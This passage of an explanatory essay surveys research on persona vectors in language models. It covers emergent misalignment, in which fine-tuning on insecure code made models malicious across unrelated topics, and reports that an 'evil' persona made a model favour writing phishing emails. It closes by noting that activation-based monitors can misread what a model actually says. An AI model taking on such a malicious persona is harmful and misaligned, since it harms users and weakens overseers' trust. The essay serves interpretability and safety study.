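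Finally, traits move together. Chen's group found that their vectors shifted jointly during fine-tuning, and Wang and colleagues' directions were not at right angles. Steering along one direction will usually change the projection onto others, so the experimenter may not know which change produced the effect. In *Persona Non Grata*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) found a trait profile that ranked among the safest when they described it in a prompt and the least safe when they steered the same model towards it, so a prompt and a vector with the same trait name evidently change the model in different ways.

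Sun and Zhang built one vector for altruism and another for expecting altruism from others. The second had more influence on the model's predictions of what another player would give, so the two vectors are at least partly distinct.

### Gateways or summaries

Beckmann and Butlin argue that persona vectors are "gateway features", single directions that control access to a wide range of behaviour in nearly every context. Their main evidence is emergent misalignment. A few thousand examples of insecure code cannot teach a model what a malicious person would say about medicine, politics or dinner guests. The model must already have been able to produce those answers, and fine-tuning made it more likely to do so. The simplest way to achieve this is to move the activations along a direction that already selects malicious behaviour. Some fine-tuning methods can do this because they can learn to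 add the same vector to every activation. Beckmann and Butlin also cite Turner and colleagues, who found that moving along persona vectors reduces training error faster than learning the narrow behaviour alone.

This is better evidence for a shared cause than steering is. Adding the vector (2, 2, 2) pushes all three mechanisms in the imaginary model at once, so we would expect all three behaviours to change. Fine-tuning, like Ben's course in starting conversations, trains one habit and leaves the others free to change or not. If invitations, exclamation marks and questions had nothing in common inside the model, training it to use more exclamation marks should change only the second number. In the fine-tuned models, the change spread from code to answers about politics and dinner guests.

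The shared cause behind the spread could be several variables rather than one. Insecure code might suggest an author who is careless, contemptuous of the user and fond of causing trouble. Each trait could have its own direction and effects, which overlap with those of the others as Thomson's small causes do. Fine-tuning would then move the model along all of these directions, and the "evil" vector would be their sum. Subtracting it would reverse most of the change, just as it would if there were only one cause. The reported results are consistent with this. Wang and colleagues found several directions related to sarcasm besides the toxic one, and Chen's group saw evil, sycophancy and hallucination shift together.

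Soligo and colleagues trained models on quite different material, bad medical advice in one case and extreme sports in another, and both models moved in nearly the same direction. Defenders of a single gateway would expect this result, but a stable bundle of traits would also produce it if carelessness and contempt go together in human writing often enough for training to raise them together every time. Comparing the directions can't separate the two explanations. Researchers would have to steer along the proposed parts one at a time, holding the overall projection fixed, and see whether different kinds of misbehaviour followed.

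Beckmann and Butlin also report that steering works best in a narrow band of central layers and has almost no effect in late ones. They take this as a sign that a persona vector acts as an early switch that must be set before the model's behaviour is determined. But a vector that summarised many mechanisms would also have to be present before the layers that use it. The pattern isn't universal, since Frising and Balcells saw no systematic difference between layers.

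In 2026, Gilg and colleagues found a direction that tracks how much a model favours a task. In the ordinary Assistant, the projection onto this direction is high for creative writing and low for writing a phishing email. When the model adopts an evil persona, the projection becomes high for the phishing email. The persona therefore seems to change how the model evaluates the task, not just the tone of its reply. This supports the claim that personas have wide effects, but either a single variable or a bundle of variables could produce them.

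The case is stronger for malice than for extraversion. Beckmann and Butlin reserve the word "persona" for stable profiles with coherent values, such as the Assistant and the evil character, and regard many other roles as shallower. They cite a study by Sturgeon and colleagues in which models playing historical figures largely kept their usual representations of which statements are true, whereas emergent misalignment changed those representations more broadly. An equivalent experiment for extraversion would train a model on one sociable habit, such as ending messages with an invitation, and check whether it also became more talkative and cheerful in unrelated conversations.

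### A handle the model does not normally use

Sampedro Mazon and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Makelov and colleagues for the warning that an intervention can act through a pathway the model does not ordinarily use. Steering with a persona direction could work this way. Similarly, an electric current through the thigh can make a leg kick, and a stronger current makes it kick harder, but electrodes don't cause ordinary kicks.

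Outgoing replies at (3, 2, 1) and reserved ones at (1, 0, 1) show how this can happen. Suppose that later layers normally use only the first number to set how sociable a reply is. The second number is higher in outgoing replies, but nothing uses it. The third is always 1 in ordinary text, but raising it would make replies more sociable. Outgoing replies have a larger projection onto the direction (0, 2, 2) because of the second number, so the direction predicts sociability. Adding it makes replies more sociable and subtracting it makes them less so, because both change the third number. The direction passes all three tests even though it leaves out the only number that the model normally uses.

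The persona direction (2, 2, 0) avoids this mistake because its third number is zero. But it still includes the useless second number, and steering strongly along this direction might trigger mechanisms that are inactive in ordinary text. One remedy is to test the parts separately, as Sampedro Mazon and colleagues did with their role vectors. In the example, adding only the second number would have no effect, while adding only the third would make replies more sociable, even though the third number is the same in ordinary outgoing and reserved replies.

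Experiments on real activations also show that what researchers can read from a model can differ from what the model uses. Harada and Hamada (2026), in *Psychological Concept Neurons*, gave Llama 3 8B the 60 statements of the BFI-2 and had it name the Big Five trait that each one describes. They looked for neurons, the individual units inside a layer, that respond mainly to statements about one trait. At layer 16, they set the neurons for a wrong trait to very high values and those for the right trait to very low ones. A linear probe, which reads the trait from the activations much as Frising and Balcells' equation does, switched to the wrong trait in over 80 per cent of cases for some traits. But when they changed neurons only in that layer, the model itself almost never named the wrong trait they had chosen. When they changed neurons throughout the model, it named the chosen trait more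 often, but still at most about half the time, and it often answered "extraversion" instead.

The model was asked to recognise traits rather than display them, and other layers may have compensated for the change in one layer. Even so, the experiment shows that researchers can strongly control a reading taken from the activations while having little control over the model's answer. A monitor based on such a reading would have reported a change that did not appear in the model's words.
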